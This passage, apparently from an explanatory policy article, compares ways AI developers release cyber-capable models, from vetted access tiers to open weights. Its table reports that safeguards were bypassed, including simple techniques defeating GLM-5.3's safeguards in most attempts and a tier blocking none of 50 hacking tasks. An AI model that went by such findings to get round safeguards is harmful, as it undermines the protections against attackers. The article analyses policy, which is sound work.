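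Scan results can be misused too, because a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to an attacker. A scanning service therefore has to confirm that the customer owns the code, which is difficult for open-source code that anyone may copy. Free scans can also give maintainers more reports than they can handle. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million for organisations that help open-source projects find and repair flaws, far more than its earlier $4 million in donations. But the $35 million is in credits for using Claude, which can pay for drafting patches but not for the time of the volunteers who must review them.

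Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, is meant to share results more widely. A town's water company could use its advice on repairs without an AI contract or staff qualified to run a model. Anthropic lists Gold Eagle among the repair efforts it supports. But a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for thieves. The best measure of Gold Eagle's success would be how many organisations install the repairs it recommends, and how soon.

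### How the arrangements compare

Wide and restricted access can work together. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, gives vetted teams access to Mythos, and sends other customers its findings. Each entry below is marked "evidence" if it rests on tests, events or published rules, and "argument" if it rests mainly on reasoning.

| Arrangement | Security | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed partner list | Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the first day, but no theft of its weights is known (evidence) | Partners started at once; other security teams waited up to 26 weeks (evidence) | Developers and officials kept their criteria and most names private (evidence) |
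| One model in two versions | Hired testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; a narrow weakness had taken Fable 5 off sale for 19 days (evidence) | The public got the general abilities nine weeks after the first partners (evidence) | Users see when a weaker model answers, but the developer alone sets the filters (evidence) |
| Vetted access | The Red Team tier blocked none of 50 hacking tasks (evidence), so safety depends on checking and watching users (argument) | Targets of two days to two weeks, with delays in the higher tiers (evidence) | Anthropic publishes its criteria but judges its own decisions (evidence) |
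| General release with an ability held back | Works only while the safeguards hold (argument) | Most uses start at once; some security work has to wait (evidence) | Good if the developer publishes its conditions for releasing the rest (argument) |
| Fixed delay | Gives a head start of known length, but may end before safeguards are ready (argument) | Everyone can plan for the date (argument) | Anyone can check whether the developer kept to it (argument) |
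| Results instead of the model | Users can't steer the model, though a list of flaws can still help an attacker (argument) | Fast where customers own the code: users of Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a weaker model (evidence) | Customers can check each finding, but not what the scanner missed (argument) |
| Open weights | Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts (evidence), and nobody can recall a copy (argument) | Immediate for anyone with suitable computers (argument) | No one can refuse a user, and outsiders can study the model, but nobody can see how people use it (argument) |
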